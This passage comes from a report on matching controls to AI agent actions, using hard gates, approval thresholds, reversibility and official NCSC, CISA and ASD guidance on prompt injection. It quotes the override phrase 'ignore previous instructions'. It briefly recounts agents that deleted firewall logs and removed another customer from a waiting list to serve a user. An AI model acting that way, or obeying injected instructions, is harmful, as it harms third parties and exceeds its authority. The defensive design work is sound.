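The formula also helps decide which control each action needs. The choice depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action and whether a fixed rule can describe the harm.

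If an action is easy to undo, *D* is small, so the expected loss is low even without a gate. False blocks could easily do more harm than the mistakes, and the model's own judgement is enough. If nobody can undo the action but a rule can describe the harm, a hard gate gives a very low *q* with few false blocks. Actions are difficult when nobody can undo them and no rule can describe the harm. A strict rule would block too much legitimate work and a loose one would miss the harm, so somebody has to review each case.

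| Action | Can someone undo it? | Can a rule describe the harm? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the production database | Only from a surviving backup | Yes | Hard gate: a credential that can't delete it |
| Paying an invoice | Often not | Mostly, by payee, amount and balance owed | Hard limit, with approval above a lower amount |
| Emailing a customer | No | The recipient, but not the content | Rule for the recipient, approval for important messages |
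| Clearing old files from a researcher's folder | Only if a copy exists | No | Approval of the list of files, or delayed deletion |
| Emptying a test table that a script can rebuild | Yes | Yes | The model's judgement |
| Editing code under version control | Yes, if it isn't deployed yet | Rarely | The model's judgement, with review before deployment |

O'Reilly's essay recommends a similar procedure. A company lists every action its agents can take and considers the worst that could happen if each ran at the wrong time. It then writes a fixed rule for every action that could do serious damage and whose details a program can check. In the essay's example, a purchasing agent may pay approved suppliers up to $50,000 but needs a person's approval above $10,000. When the agent proposes a payment of $1.2 million, the rule rejects the payment without anyone having to work out whether the agent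 was fooled.

The gate works only if the agent proposes the payment as a structured call with a separate field for the amount. If the agent writes "please pay Acme" in prose, another model has to interpret the sentence, and the gate can fail when that model makes a mistake.

The essay also classifies actions rather than agents, which suits general assistants. In one session, a coding agent might summarise a file, write a program, run it and query company data. Giving the agent enough permission for the most dangerous action would give it too much for the others. The essay proposes that the agent hold no dangerous permissions by default and request one for each action, to be granted or denied under a fixed rule. The permission then expires. This limits what the agent can reach, but any program it runs still needs a sandbox.

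For the actions left to approval, a company can estimate when asking is worthwhile. Let *r* be the chance that the proposed action is destructive, *s* the chance that the approver notices, and *a* the cost of asking. Asking pays if

*r* × *s* × *D* > *a*.

Suppose asking for approval costs $2 of somebody's time and the approver notices half of the bad actions. If a destructive action would cause $100,000 of damage, asking is worthwhile when more than one action in 25,000 is destructive. For a scratch table that costs $50 to rebuild, asking is worthwhile only when more than 8% of actions are destructive. These thresholds are somewhat too low, because the share of bad actions the approver notices, *s*, falls as requests increase.

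Making an action reversible is often easier than improving the control on it. Delaying permanent deletion for two days makes clearing a folder reversible, so the agent can do it without asking. Holding outgoing email for ten minutes can help in the same way, but only if somebody checks the outbox. Nobody can reliably take back a bank transfer that has left the country or a secret that an outsider has read, so actions like these still need a hard gate or a careful approver.

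None of this prevents harm done through a permitted action, such as filing the false pressure report. For that, the operator can only consider how the output will be used. If people always check the gauge before acting on a report, a false one is reversible and the model's judgement may be enough, but if the report shuts a valve automatically, the control should be on the valve.

### Official guidance

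In an article by David C, published on 8 December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of a prompt injection attack. In the formula, that means working on *p*, *q* and *D* together. To estimate the impact, a designer should imagine giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The centre suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if the organisation couldn't tolerate the risk that remains after all the protections.

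David C also recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's email should lose access to any tool the company wouldn't give a stranger. The rule limits damage very well, because a successful injection gives the attacker no new privileges. But it would also prevent a lot of useful work. A support agent that reads a customer's complaint could no longer issue the refund unless a separate gate or a person authorised it.

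The article casts doubt on filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. It also advises logging failed tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine their approach, so a run of failures may warn the operator before an attack succeeds.

The British agency then co-wrote broader guidance on agents, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners described the deleted firewall logs in this document. The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. They say a person should approve system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, and that requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person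 has reviewed them.

The guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval, so they can't rely only on training the agent to ask for it. For high-impact actions, it recommends issuing credentials just in time, so that the agent doesn't hold powerful ones while doing other work. Until standards mature, it says, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

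Approval by several agents could add very little protection if they run on the same model and read the same material, because they may all make the same mistake. The guidance suggests this kind of approval for actions with moderate stakes, and approval by a person as well for high stakes. A company that follows this advice should at least use different models, then test how often they miss the same bad action.

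On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice, recommending minimal permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. It also listed strong model alignment, alongside security controls, as a way to keep agents within their authority. On 11 August, the Directorate (2026) responded to a reported incident with advice for individuals. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted, and couldn't undo the removal.

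That harm is easy to describe in a rule: someone acting for one customer may not change another customer's place on the waiting list. But only the list's owner can enforce the rule. The user can only supervise the agent or not give it the task. The advice recommends both having a person review and approve the agent's actions and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The May guidance gives organisations the same limit on tasks. In the formula, this limit keeps *D* low whatever the values of *p* and *q*. That is sensible for an organisation that can't estimate either value, but it may be too strict for one that can. The read-only agent in the example works with sensitive production data, so the guidance seems to rule it out. If the company has also dealt with the risk of leaks, by following the guidance it would give up 9,600 useful tasks a year to avoid an expected $1,000 in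 destroyed data.
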